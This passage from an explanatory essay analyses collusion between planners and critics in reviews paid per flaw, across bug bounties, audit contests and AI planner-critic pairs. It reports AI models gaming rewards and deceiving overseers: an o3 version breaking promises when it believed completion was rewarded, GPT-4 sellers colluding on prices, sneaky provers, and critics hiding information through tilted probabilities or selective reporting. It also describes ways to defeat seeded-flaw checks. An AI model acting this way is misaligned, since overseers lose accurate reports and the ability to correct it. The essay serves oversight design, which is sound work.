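In a public exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky replied that twenty entities much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if it made them all better off. He could believe weaker systems would fail to coordinate, but he doubted they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler answered that systems with narrow, time-limited tasks could still be excellent at engineering, planning and testing defences. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much useful work people can get from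 AIs that don't pursue broad goals of their own.

Christiano objects that Yudkowsky pays too much attention to what the AIs would gain. Developers can keep training and searching until they have a critic that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals, so they don't have to persuade one to be honest. He writes that Yudkowsky's argument requires both that the AIs will cooperate and that the behaviour developers can check and select for won't work as a safeguard. He also thinks early AIs are unlikely to cooperate by reading each other's code, because the systems will be too messy for anyone to understand that way.

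This reply is strong where planting flaws lowers a score that developers can measure. It is weaker against a critic with an aim beyond the score. Christiano himself says that, beyond some level of ability, models with many different motives would do well in training, because a good score preserves their influence. Such a critic might raise excellent objections to a thousand practice plans and say nothing about the one plan that affects its aim. Developers can select for its behaviour on the practice plans, but they need another reason to expect the same behaviour on that plan.

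Yudkowsky has not softened his view. He and Nate Soares compare overseers to children governing a city of sociopaths in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. The children can pay informers from a chest of treasure, but only until the sociopaths can seize the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs would be most tempted when helping people make a safe superintelligence, because success would end the AIs' own chance of taking control. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* likewise argues that AIs with conflicting goals would still ally against people who tried to play them off against each other.

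*cooperation with and between agis* (2022) suggests that the truth probably lies between the two positions. It also suggests that AIs will have better tools for cooperating with each other than with people, and compares them to politicians, whose limited ability to collude helps make the US constitution work.

These arguments are mostly about incentives, and the managers can't use them to estimate how likely their own planner and critic are to collude. The habit that a carelessly designed team score produces can form whichever side is right, because it requires neither aims nor great intelligence.

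### What opposed scores leave open

The best-known use of opposed scores is AI debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving et al., 2018) proposed that two models argue in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. Each model trains to maximise its chance of winning, so one gains only if the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". A critic in this position should attack any flaw it can prove, and a planner should avoid leaving such flaws in its plan.

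However, giving a planner and a critic opposite scores does not guarantee that they will have opposite goals. In his exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky accepted that if two AIs had exactly opposite goals, at least one might have a reason to betray the other. He doubted that anyone could create such a pair, because current training doesn't give developers that much control over what a model pursues. If a planner and a critic both have the goal of getting the same plan approved, a rule that gives one a point whenever the other loses one may not stop them from colluding.

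The critic also has to discover the behaviour that the scores favour during training. An algorithm cannot reinforce an objection that the critic never tries, so a critic that starts with mild comments may stay mild even if harsher ones would win. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, therefore asks for guarantees that the models explore enough strategies. The sketch is about an AI that might sabotage research inside an AI company. To rely on debate, developers would have to show that the AI has become good at the game, that playing well means being mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. Opposed scores help with the first two claims but don't establish either.

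*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the related complaint that theorists have mostly studied whether a judge can check an answer with the debaters' help, and have neglected whether training will produce a model that gives right answers.

A debater can also win honestly while pursuing something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with true claims in many ways, and can choose among them for another purpose. In their model, the debater pursues a hidden objective as long as its chance of winning stays above an acceptable level. They apply this to a debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any of them. Because the judge has to allow for small errors, the reporting side can shift its probabilities slightly to convey information about an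 unrelated matter.

The amount conveyed grows with the square of the tilt until nothing remains to disclose. It can also grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so many tiny tilts may add up. Holland and colleagues suggest checking whether the errors lean the same way over several rounds. This takes the judge extra work and limits only this strategy. Their result is mathematical, and they don't report a model doing this on its own. But a critic that knows of twenty real flaws in the migration plan can similarly report only the five that lead the managers to the conclusion it favours, and every report will pass their checks.

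Making the critic oppose the planner creates another problem, because a model trained to win may learn to persuade the judge instead of informing them. Some of this pressure comes from forcing the critic to attack everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lets the critic agree with a proposed answer, so it doesn't have to argue against a sound one. But an overseer who allows this can no longer treat agreement alone as suspicious.

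*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by replacing the contest between models with mediation. The models work together to find where they disagree, examine the evidence and either reach a consensus or isolate the point that divides them. Weaker models judged the truth correctly 62.1% of the time with this method, against 49.2% with standard debate. The models are instructed to cooperate, not trained on a shared score. But if a developer trained such a pair and rewarded it for each disagreement it resolved, the two models would gain by starting with more disagreements.

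## What do experiments with AI models show?

Researchers train language models to put flaws into software so that other models can practise repairing them. These experiments show what models produce when a trainer rewards one for making flaws and another for dealing with them. They can't show whether a planner would plant flaws on its own, because the researchers ask for the flaws openly. Other experiments contain different parts of the scheme, such as an author and a critic that train together, or two models that can both profit by acting together.

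### Models that break code for others to repair

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) used one 32-billion-parameter model both to create bugs and to fix them. As the setter, the model explores a real software project, breaks part of it and weakens the project's tests so they no longer reveal the damage. Automatic checks then confirm that the bug is real. As the solver, the model is given the damaged software and the tests a repair must pass, and it gets eight attempts. Each attempt scores 1 point if it passes all the tests and -1 otherwise.

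The setter's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed. If some succeed and some fail, the setter gets

1 − 1.8s

The setter loses 0.8 points if the solver's attempts all succeed or all fail, and one point if the bug fails the automatic checks. It gains 0.775 points for a bug that the solver repairs in one of eight attempts, but loses 0.575 for one that the solver repairs in seven of eight. The critic in the earlier example found nine in ten planted flaws. If the solver repaired bugs at that rate, the setter would lose about 0.62 points per bug.

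The pair would gain very little from easy bugs. The solver's average reward is 2s − 1, so the two rewards add up to 0.2s whenever at least one attempt succeeds. If the setter switches from bugs that the solver repairs once in eight attempts to bugs that it always repairs, the total rises only from 0.025 to 0.2, because the setter loses 1.575 points while the solver gains 1.75. These changes nearly cancel only because the trainer averages the solver's eight rewards. If it instead summed all nine rewards, the model would earn 7.2 points for the easy bug and lose about 5.2 for the hard one.

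In one version of the experiment, the instructions simply asked for bugs, and the model tended to make trivial ones by changing a single line, such as turning a 0 into a 1. The solver learned least from these. Wei and colleagues got better results by telling the setter to delete large pieces of code or undo old changes. With this method, the model's scores rose by 10.4 and 7.8 points on two standard tests of software repair. A colluding pair might well make one-line bugs too, but the plain instructions are a likelier cause here because the setter's reward penalized bugs that were easy to repair.

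Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding the setter for any valid bug, regardless of the solver's results. This worked almost as well. They suspect that a single success rate is too noisy for the setter to learn much from. That limits what we can learn about collusion from the experiment, because a setter that hardly responds to the solver's results has little chance of learning to coordinate with the solver.

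Wei and colleagues worry more about what a very capable setter would do. With eight attempts per bug, the setter gets the most reward from bugs that the solver repairs about 20% of the time. Harder bugs are risky, since the solver will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time on a bug it can repair in only 5% of attempts. The setter could get the ideal rate by making the software fail at random and scrambling the code so that the solver can't find the cause. It would then collect its best reward indefinitely while the solver learned nothing. Wei and colleagues work this out in theory and don't report a model doing it. The setter would gain at the solver's expense, whereas a contractor who plants flaws shares the profit with the reviewer.

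*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the setter and the solver as separate models from the same base. In a preliminary test, the solver made four attempts at each of 63 bugs. It failed every attempt on 47, succeeded every time on 3, and had mixed results on 13. Most of the bugs were therefore too hard for the solver, whereas a colluding setter would have produced mostly bugs that the solver could fix.

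Liang and colleagues added a third model, a teacher that does not change during training, to find bugs the solver could learn from. The setter earns 1 point if the solver fails all four attempts but the teacher succeeds in at least two, or if the solver has mixed results and the teacher does better. Other valid bugs earn nothing. The solver's success rate on a standard test rose from 27.7% to 31.7%.

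This reward leaves more room for one model to do the other a favour. Suppose the solver and the teacher can both repair a bug every time. The solver then averages 1 point and the setter gets nothing. If the solver deliberately failed one attempt in four, its average would fall to 0.75, but the setter would earn 1, raising their total from 1 to 1.75. The solver would benefit only if the trainer added more than a quarter of the setter's reward to the solver's. Liang and colleagues add none of it, so training should discourage the favour.

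Most comparable systems also reward the setter for difficulty. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives the common formula as 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, for problems that the solver sometimes gets right. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) discards problems that the solver always or never solves, and *Survive or Collapse* (2026) uses an automatic gate to decide which problems enter training. Under rules like these, a setter gains little from a flaw that its partner always finds, whereas the contractor and the reviewer earn most when the reviewer finds every planted flaw. We can therefore learn little from these systems about what a planner would do if it shared the critic's reward.

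Some experiments reward both models for a defective problem. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), the setter, which writes the problems, earns 1 point when the solver's answers are neither unanimous nor all different. Where there is no answer key, an answer counts as correct if it is the most common one. If seven out of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, the setter and those seven attempts all earn their reward. *Search Self-play* (2025) guards against bad questions by also requiring that the solver can answer them when it has supporting documents. Without this condition, the setter could beat the solver by asking questions paired with wrong answers.

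### False labels and false findings

A model that writes problems can also mislead the model that assesses them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found unexpected solutions. One concerns ACES, a system for producing varied programming puzzles. One model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each required, such as recursion. The goal was to fill an archive with puzzles covering every combination of skills.

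In a test that started with only three puzzles, the writer began to claim in comments that a puzzle needed several advanced skills when the code was simple and unrelated to them. The labeller repeated the claims, and the archive filled with puzzles that only looked varied. The researchers solved this by showing the labeller the code without the comments.

The labeller had no reward to gain from its mistakes, so this was not collusion. But the two models still produced an undeserved record of success without any agreement between them. A planner could mislead the managers in a similar way by noting in the margin that step 40 lacked a backup, because a critic that merely copied the note would look perceptive.

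Dharna and colleagues also describe Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. It resembles a critic paid per flaw, because it kept the prompts that an evaluator scored highest. Some of these prompts confused the evaluator as well as the target model. The evaluator then marked safe answers as unsafe, and the archive of saved prompts filled up with attacks that didn't work. These were false reports, which are also a problem for Google's bug bounty. A more reliable evaluator reduced the false reports in Rainbow Teaming.

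### Authors and critics in training

In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. Human contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described what they had added, and OpenAI trained the critic on these examples. CriticGPT caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code, but it also reported some bugs that did not exist. The inserted bugs were seeded flaws, made by people who worked for the overseer and had no share in the critic's reward.

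In another OpenAI experiment that year, a model called the prover wrote solutions to school mathematics problems and a smaller model, the verifier, judged them. The prover sometimes played a "sneaky" role, in which it was rewarded for writing wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. A model can therefore learn to plant errors chosen for their effect on another model. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as a case of models learning to cheat too subtly for their judge to notice. The sneaky prover gains only when the verifier misses the error, unlike a planner that shares a critic's reward, which gains when the critic reports it.

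Zhang and colleagues come closer with a method that rewards a critic for improving another model's answers. Most of that model's first answers were good towards the end of training, but this is only mildly reassuring because the model earned nothing for writing bad ones.

### Coordination without an agreement

In experiments with simulated markets, both models have something to gain. In 2024 the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers. Each copy could see past prices and its own seller's results, and was told to maximize long-run profit. The copies could not message each other and nobody told them to collude, but their prices settled above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went.

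This is good evidence that language models can reach an outcome that benefits both of them at other people's expense without an explicit agreement. It does not show that a planner and a critic would do the same. The sellers compete over many rounds, so each can punish the other for cutting its price. A planner and a critic can't do this if they start every plan with no memory of the last one. Both sellers also gained from high prices, while a planner that is scored separately from the critic loses by planting a flaw.

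The experiment is most relevant to a planner and a critic that share a score and work together repeatedly. Even then, the planner has to find a flaw that its critic will report, which is harder than copying a price.

### Do models learn to pursue the reward?

A model may behave well in training because it does what its developers want or what it believes will score well. These explanations are hard to tell apart when the score rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their work. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

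Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred a certain style of code and users who preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If the first copy used the style in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model followed its users instead, the gap would be in the other direction.

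They applied this test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, on average, over 14 coding tests. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completed tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

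The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not make a mostly honest model dishonest. The model usually broke the promise to begin with, and it started keeping the promise once the documents led it to believe that honesty was rewarded.

Models that had learned to cheat on their tests also responded more to the grader. The average gap for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 33 to 86 points after researchers trained it to cheat. A second model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less after similar training.

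These results may not hold for other models. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo probably had much less of this training than o3, which could explain the difference. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and could not rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one side.

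The variety of training tasks may matter as well as the length of training. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking is more likely when tasks are more diverse, because a habit that works on one task may fail on the next, while aiming for the reward works on all of them. If so, a planner trained only on migration plans would be more likely to pick up a narrow habit, and a general-purpose model would be more likely to work out what its grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

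### What this means for a critic paid per flaw

A reward-seeking critic would try to report as many verifiable flaws as it could, which is what the managers want, but it can't add flaws to the plan. A reward-seeking planner that loses points for each flaw would try to avoid them. So when the two are scored separately, reward-seeking gives the planner no reason to collude with the critic, and may even make it more careful.

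If the team score rewards repairs, reward-seeking would draw both models towards planting flaws. The managers could tell the planner not to leave flaws in on purpose, but the o3 result suggests that this would be weak protection. The late version of o3 usually broke an explicit promise when it believed that the grader rewarded completing the task. The conclusion about weak protection is an inference, because the model in that test had no partner and planted no flaws.

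The planner might also plant flaws out of habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about the reward. A planner that habitually leaves out backups might keep doing so whatever it believed about its grader, and a test for reward-seeking would then miss the problem.

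How quickly could such a habit spread? Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a pair scores 10 for a plan that is sound from the start and 13 for one in which it repairs three easy mistakes. Let p be the share of drafts that contain the mistakes. If each kind of draft becomes more common in proportion to its score, the share grows in one round by

p(1 − p) × 3 / (10 + 3p)

This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a trait. If the share starts at one draft in twenty, it rises by about 1.4 percentage points in the first round and passes half after twelve rounds. The number of rounds is only an illustration, because real training algorithms don't follow this rule exactly and a planner can also learn to avoid mistakes for other reasons.

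Flaws can spread even if nobody rewards them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy model in which the reward depends only on the quality of an action. Training still makes an unrewarded trait more common if it tends to occur in high-quality actions. The trait becomes rarer if it tends to occur in poor actions, and it can't spread if no action has it at first.

Migration plans could develop flaws in the same way. If the managers prefer plans that finish quickly, and quick plans more often skip the backup, training may produce more plans without backups. The critic would then have more to report, though neither model had gained anything from the flaws themselves. An overseer who saw more plans without backups could not conclude from this alone that the critic's reward was the cause.

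### The missing experiment

The experiments differ in which parts of the scheme they contain.

| Experiment | Was the author free to produce sound work? | Did a partner gain by dealing with the flaws? | Did the author gain when the partner succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues and Liang and colleagues | No, its task was to make bugs | Yes | Mostly not, since easy bugs earned it nothing or lost points |
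| CriticGPT | No, contractors inserted the bugs | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only if its own final answer improved |
| GPT-4 as a seller | There was no work to review | There were no flaws | Both sellers gained from high prices |
| Højmark and colleagues | Yes | There was no partner | There was no partner |

None of these experiments lets a planner choose between a sound plan and a flawed one while it shares the reward a critic earns for finding flaws. To test whether planners would plant flaws in that situation, researchers could ask a planner for sound migration plans and never mention planting flaws. A critic would report flaws, the planner would revise the plan, and the researchers would run both drafts on a simulated computer system to count the real flaws, including any the critic missed. One group of planner-critic pairs would share 10 points for a sound final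 plan and 1 point for each flaw they repaired. A second group would share only the 10 points, to show how careless a planner becomes when it can rely on a critic to find its mistakes. In a third group, the planner would lose a point for every flaw that earned the critic one. The main measure of planting would be how many more flaws the first group's planners put in their first drafts than the second group's planners did.

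A planner's plans might also contain more flaws because it had become worse at planning. To check, the researchers could ask it for plans that no critic would review. If those plans were sound, the planner had kept the skill and was leaving flaws in only when a critic was there to find them. The researchers could also swap critics between pairs. If a critic found far more flaws in its own partner's plans than an equally good critic from another pair did, the two models had probably adapted to each other.

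The researchers would need to train several pairs in each group. Suppose 8% of first drafts contain a serious flaw when repairs earn a bonus, compared with 5% when they don't. With 1,000 plans from each group, this difference would be unlikely to come from which plans were sampled. But if all the plans in a group came from a single planner, the difference could still come from chance in that planner's training.

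If the planner did plant flaws, the method of Højmark and colleagues could help explain why. The researchers would train one copy of the planner on documents saying that repairs still earned a bonus, and another on documents saying that the bonus had ended. If only the second copy stopped planting flaws, the planner had been doing it for the bonus. If both copies continued, the planting was more likely a habit.

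## How can an overseer detect these frauds or remove their profit?

The managers have to approve a migration plan long before anyone runs that experiment. With a human contractor and reviewer, they can work from the joint payoff of a planted flaw:

sR − P − c − qF

This came to $450 in the first example. A measure against planting has to lower the reward R or the ally's chance s of collecting it, or raise the author's loss P, the cost c of the arrangement, the chance q of exposure or the penalty F for fraud. It should not make suppression more attractive.

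### Who may claim the reward

The easiest measure is an eligibility rule. Mozilla's ban on people who contributed the buggy code also covers its employees and contractors, and its *Bug Bounty Program FAQ* extends the ban to people who reviewed the code. For *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018) read the rules of 111 programmes on HackerOne and found that some also excluded employees.

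Such a rule cuts s to zero for an author who claims under their own name. Mozilla loses little by it beyond an occasional report from a programmer who would have wanted to be paid. But if the author claims through an ally or an alias, s returns to its old value, because neither name appears in the code's history. Mozilla also cannot treat every claimant who learned of a flaw second-hand as a suspect, because it sometimes pays people for flaws they did not discover. For instance, someone who catches attackers using an unknown flaw in Firefox may get the bounty.

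The seven days that Mozilla gives its own automated tools to find a flaw also lower s. In an earlier version of Mozilla's rules, the week began when the programmer added the code, so a newly planted flaw could earn nothing unless internal checks missed it for a week. If such checks caught 60% of planted flaws, the ally's chance of collecting would fall from 90% to 36%, and the pair would lose $90 on average, unless the author had tested the flaw on the same tools first. The rule also hurts honest researchers, since one who beats the tools by a day or two may get nothing. Mozilla accepts that the longer window may affect more reports, but hopes it will push researchers towards original work.

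When two outsiders report the same flaw within 48 hours, Mozilla splits the bounty between them. If one report is better, Mozilla splits the amount the weaker report deserves and pays the better reporter something extra. This is fairer than paying only the person who reported ten minutes earlier. It also makes planting a flaw less profitable, because an honest rival who reports it a day after the author's ally takes half the money.

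The split could also help a critic who is hoarding a flaw, if a programmer on the project can see new reports and warn the critic when a rival reports it. The critic can then file at once and still get half the reward. Under the waiting rule, the critic now holds back while the daily rise in the reward exceeds half of hR instead of all of it, and so will tolerate about twice the daily risk of a rival report. Mozilla's earlier rules allowed 72 hours for the second report, and the current, shorter window leaves less time for a warning.

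Other rules directly discourage critics from delaying their reports. A constant reward removes most of the reason to wait, which is partly why Google ended its Pwnium contest. The delivery company DoorDash's "No stockpiling" rule requires bug hunters to report all variants of a flaw at once. This would stop a critic from reporting six versions of one mistake one at a time, but only if DoorDash could tell when the critic learned of each.

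### False names in audit contests

If an overseer splits a reward among everyone who reports a flaw, one person can profit by reporting it several times. This is a known weakness of audit contests, in which a blockchain project offers a pot of money and anyone may search its code for flaws before a deadline. The organisers give points for each valid finding and divide the pot in proportion to the points.

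Drastic Watermelon (2025), in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, published by the auditing firm yAudit, works through a common formula. If n people submit the same serious flaw, each gets

10 × 0.9^(n−1) / n

points. The 0.9 is there to discourage copies, because each extra submission shrinks the total. With three submissions from three people, each person earns 2.7 points. If one of them adds two copies under false names, there are five submissions worth 1.31 points each, and the cheat's three earn 3.94. The two honest finders drop from 2.7 points to 1.31.

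A participant who submits copies of a finding loses points if nobody else has found the flaw. A sole finder gets 10 points for one submission and 9 for two. A cheating participant therefore needs to know whether others have found it, which is normally hard to guess. But some contests judge submissions while the contest is still running, so a participant can submit once, see that the judges have marked the finding as a duplicate, and add copies before the deadline.

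A planted flaw doesn't need copies, since the ally hopes to be the only one to report it. But the formula still favours planting, because a flaw that only the ally finds earns 10 points, nearly four times what each person gets when three report the same ordinary mistake. Code4rena, the platform that invented these contests, also gave 10% of its main prize pool to whoever found the most high- or medium-severity flaws that no one else reported. An ally who knew about a few well-hidden planted flaws could have won that too.

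Code4rena later changed the 0.9 to 0.85. In the same example, one submission among three then earns 2.41 points and three among five earn 3.13, so the gain from copying falls from about 1.24 points to 0.72. A lower factor would reduce the gain further. But when many honest people have found a flaw, a second submission nearly doubles a cheat's share before the formula shrinks it, so only a factor of 0.5 or less makes copying unprofitable in every case. At 0.5, three honest people who found the same flaw would get 0.83 points each, instead of the 2.7 they would get at 0.9.

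Checking identities punishes fewer honest people. Code4rena banned collusion and multiple accounts, and for contests from March 23, 2026, it required participants to prove their identity once they had earned $1,000 in total. This raises c for anyone who wants to use a dozen names. Drastic Watermelon adds that a cheat would need separate internet addresses and browsers, staggered submission times and several writing styles. But each alias could earn up to $1,000 before the check, and a programmer's friend would pass it with a real passport.

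Code4rena's version of the formula is no longer in use, because the platform decided to shut down in 2026, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'* (2026). In 2025, Drastic Watermelon attributed the older version to two other platforms, Sherlock and Cantina.

### Changing what the partners gain and lose

Charging the contractor for each flaw raises P, but it also raises what the contractor will pay a critic to stay silent. A bonus for good work has the same effect, and staff may resent it less. Ozment discusses Schechter's suggestion that a company could use bug reports to decide engineers' rewards, and thinks this might reduce the temptation to collude. If a planted flaw would cost the engineer a $500 bonus, the pair's gain of $450 becomes a loss of $50. But an honest mistake would also cost the engineer the bonus, which gives the engineer more reason to bribe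 whoever finds it.

The managers could instead lower R by paying the reviewer partly through a flat fee. With a flat fee and $400 per flaw, the expected reward for a planted flaw is $360 and the pair lose $90. The pair still do better by reporting an honest mistake than by staying silent, because the reviewer gains $400 and the contractor loses only $300. But the reviewer has less incentive to search. If looking for a flaw costs the reviewer $200 of effort and succeeds half the time, the expected reward only just covers that effort. The reviewer receives the flat fee even without looking, so the managers would need another way to find out whether the reviewer was looking.

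The managers could also take back the reward if a fraud is exposed later. This does little when exposure is rare. At a 5% chance of exposure, it takes only another $45 from the pair on average. It works better if the managers hold the money for a year and keep investigating. If that raised the chance of exposure to 20%, the higher expected fine would cut the pair's expected gain to $150, and the risk of losing the reward would turn that gain into an expected loss of $30. However, honest reviewers would also have to wait a year for their pay, and some would leave to work elsewhere.

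Ozment also proposes withholding part of a reward, but his aim is to stop testers from selling a flaw to criminals after reporting it. The tester loses a fraction of the reward if attackers use the flaw before the company repairs it. He insists that the company must always pay some of the reward, because otherwise testers would have no reason to report flaws that are already on sale. The company could itself leak the flaw to avoid paying the full reward, but Ozment thinks the damage to its reputation would usually outweigh the saving.

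A reward for reporting an offer to collude makes it dangerous to look for a partner. If the contractor proposes planting one flaw, the reviewer could gain at most the pair's whole $450, so a $500 reward for reporting the contractor is better. The reward would have to be much higher to compete with the ten-flaw scheme, which earned the pair about $5,150.

The contractor and the reviewer could also collude to collect this reward. They could stage an offer, report it and share the money, and they would profit whenever the reward exceeded the contractor's penalty and their other costs. So the contractor's penalty has to be larger than the reviewer's reward. The managers should also ask for evidence such as written messages, because a reviewer could invent the offer, as Macdaniel and Berry invented the robbery for which Joshua Kidden was executed.

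Ozment's sting operations target the other partner, the engineer. Security officers pose as outside testers and try to entice engineers into planting flaws. If one in ten such approaches is a sting and each sting that succeeds brings a $2,000 fine, even an engineer whose real partners hand over the full $450 can expect only about $205 per approach. Stings would have to make up about 18% of approaches to remove the expected gain. They don't deter an engineer who colludes with a friend of ten years or works alone under an alias, and honest engineers may not like working for a company that tries to corrupt them. Ozment recommends combining stings with contractual penalties for colluding engineers.

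### Random pairing and several critics

The best evidence for keeping the two sides apart comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, they assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditors from a central pool and had an independent agency recheck some readings without warning. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

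Under the old system, an audit was 29 percentage points more likely than a recheck to show that a factory met the limit for a pollutant. The reform cut these false reports by 23 points, or about 80 per cent, according to 3ie's summary of the study. The same auditors reported more truthfully at factories in the reformed group than at factories that had hired them directly. Factories in the reformed group also polluted less by the end of the study.

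These auditors were suppressing bad news, and nobody planted pollution for them to find, but the experiment is still good evidence that critics' honesty depends on who chooses and pays them. The old system already had safeguards. For example, an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence. But the regulator's review of the auditors was mostly a formality. Auditors lied most about the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty, which fits the argument that critics can charge more for silence when the author has more to lose.

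Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random pairing. They did find that paying for accuracy had a separate effect.

Random pairing lowers s for planted flaws. If the managers draw one reviewer from a pool of ten and the contractor has one ally in it, the ally's chance of collecting drops from 90% to 9%, and the pair lose $360 on average. The managers must make the draw after the contractor has handed over the final plan. Otherwise the contractor can wait to see who gets the job before deciding whether to plant anything. A contractor who plants a flaw anyway, and whose ally isn't drawn, may leave the erasure at step 40 in the plan.

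This measure suits a review with a closed list of critics. It can't keep the ally out of an open bounty, where anyone may report a flaw.

Hiding the reviewer's identity from the contractor raises c and makes bribes harder to offer. The managers, or a third party they trust, still need to know who the reviewer is, because hiding it from them would protect people who use aliases. Secrecy helps most against a contractor looking for a stranger to bribe. It won't stop two friends from colluding, since the reviewer can phone the contractor and say who got the job.

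Using several independent reviewers reduces the profit from both frauds, as rivals do in an open bounty. Together they also find more flaws than one reviewer would. Laszka and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put seven security flaws into a piece of code. No single participant found all seven, but a random half of the participants together had a 95% chance of doing so. But the managers would have to pay every reviewer, and all of them except the ally may still miss a well-hidden planted flaw.

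### Separate AI models and shared errors

Giving an AI planner no share of the critic's score is the equivalent of cutting the ally's payment. In the earlier example, planting flaws raised the planner's reward only if its share was more than a third. Training the two models separately also prevents them from adapting to each other's habits, but it makes the critic less specialised in that planner's honest mistakes.

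Even if each model has its own score, the managers can bring back a shared score through their purchasing decisions. If they try out twenty planner-critic pairs and keep the ones that report the most repairs, they favour planners that make mistakes their partner critics can find. They would do better to choose planners by the quality of their first drafts and critics by their results on other planners' work.

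Buying the planner and the critic from different developers makes it harder for either model to predict the other. But it also means sending a confidential plan to a second company, and the second-best developer's model may be a weaker critic. With AI, managers can also run a sting thousands of times, using a fake critic to propose a deal to the planner. However, a planner that recognised the tests might refuse every time and still accept a real offer.

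Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on flawed solutions in medicine, science, programming and other subjects. Both models and people often missed faulty reasoning when the conclusion was correct. In the hardest set, where arguments reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reasons, the best model identified the fault 40% of the time and a human expert 26%, compared with 77% and 60% on the wider set of programming arguments.

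This suggests a shared blind spot, though Recchia and colleagues don't report how often any two models missed the same items. The human experts disagreed with each other a good deal on the hardest set, so some of those faults may be matters of opinion. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's best may do better. Even so, a migration plan that moves the records successfully on a test machine but is unsafe for some other reason could get past critics from several companies in the same way.

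The managers can test two critics on a set of known flaws and measure for themselves how many both miss. If each critic finds 60% of the flaws and their misses are unrelated, they should miss the same flaw about 16 times in 100. If they miss the same flaw 35 times in 100, the second critic finds only 5 flaws that the first missed.

### Records of changes and payments

Records raise q. A software company can use the history of changes to its code to list every flaw by author and see who reported it, then look for an unusual number of reports from one critic about one programmer. The managers would have to ask the contractor for every draft of the migration plan, and a contractor with several employees could put the erasure under somebody else's name.

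Payment records can connect a false name to a real person, as they did for HackerOne's dishonest employee. In Ozment's design, a trusted third party pays the rewards, so an accomplice must identify themselves to that party, which may notice a link to the company. A payment from the reviewer to the contractor is harder to find because the managers have no right to see the reviewer's bank account, and the reviewer may reward the contractor with a favour or a referral instead of money.

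When the author and critic are AI models, the overseer should keep the scoring rules as well as the messages, because the models can learn to collude without exchanging messages.

### Seeded flaws

The managers can also insert known flaws and count how many the reviewer reports, which shows whether the reviewer has searched at all. If they insert 20 flaws and the reviewer reports 12 of them (60%) along with 9 real ones, they can estimate that those 9 are also about 60% of the real total. The plan would then have had about 15 real flaws, of which six are still unreported. This estimate assumes that the inserted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones.

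Seeds also make suppression riskier, because a reviewer who has agreed to overlook the contractor's mistakes can't be sure which ones are the contractor's and might leave a seed unreported. Laszka and colleagues report that Square used something similar in a bounty: it hid a secret flag in its system and offered $1,000 to anyone who found it.

The contractor can defeat the test by comparing the reviewer's copy with the original plan, since every difference is a seeded flaw. The contractor passes the list to the reviewer, who reports all 20 and appears very skilled, and the two can then safely suppress any other flaws they choose. So the managers should also test the reviewer on plans by authors the reviewer has no connection with.

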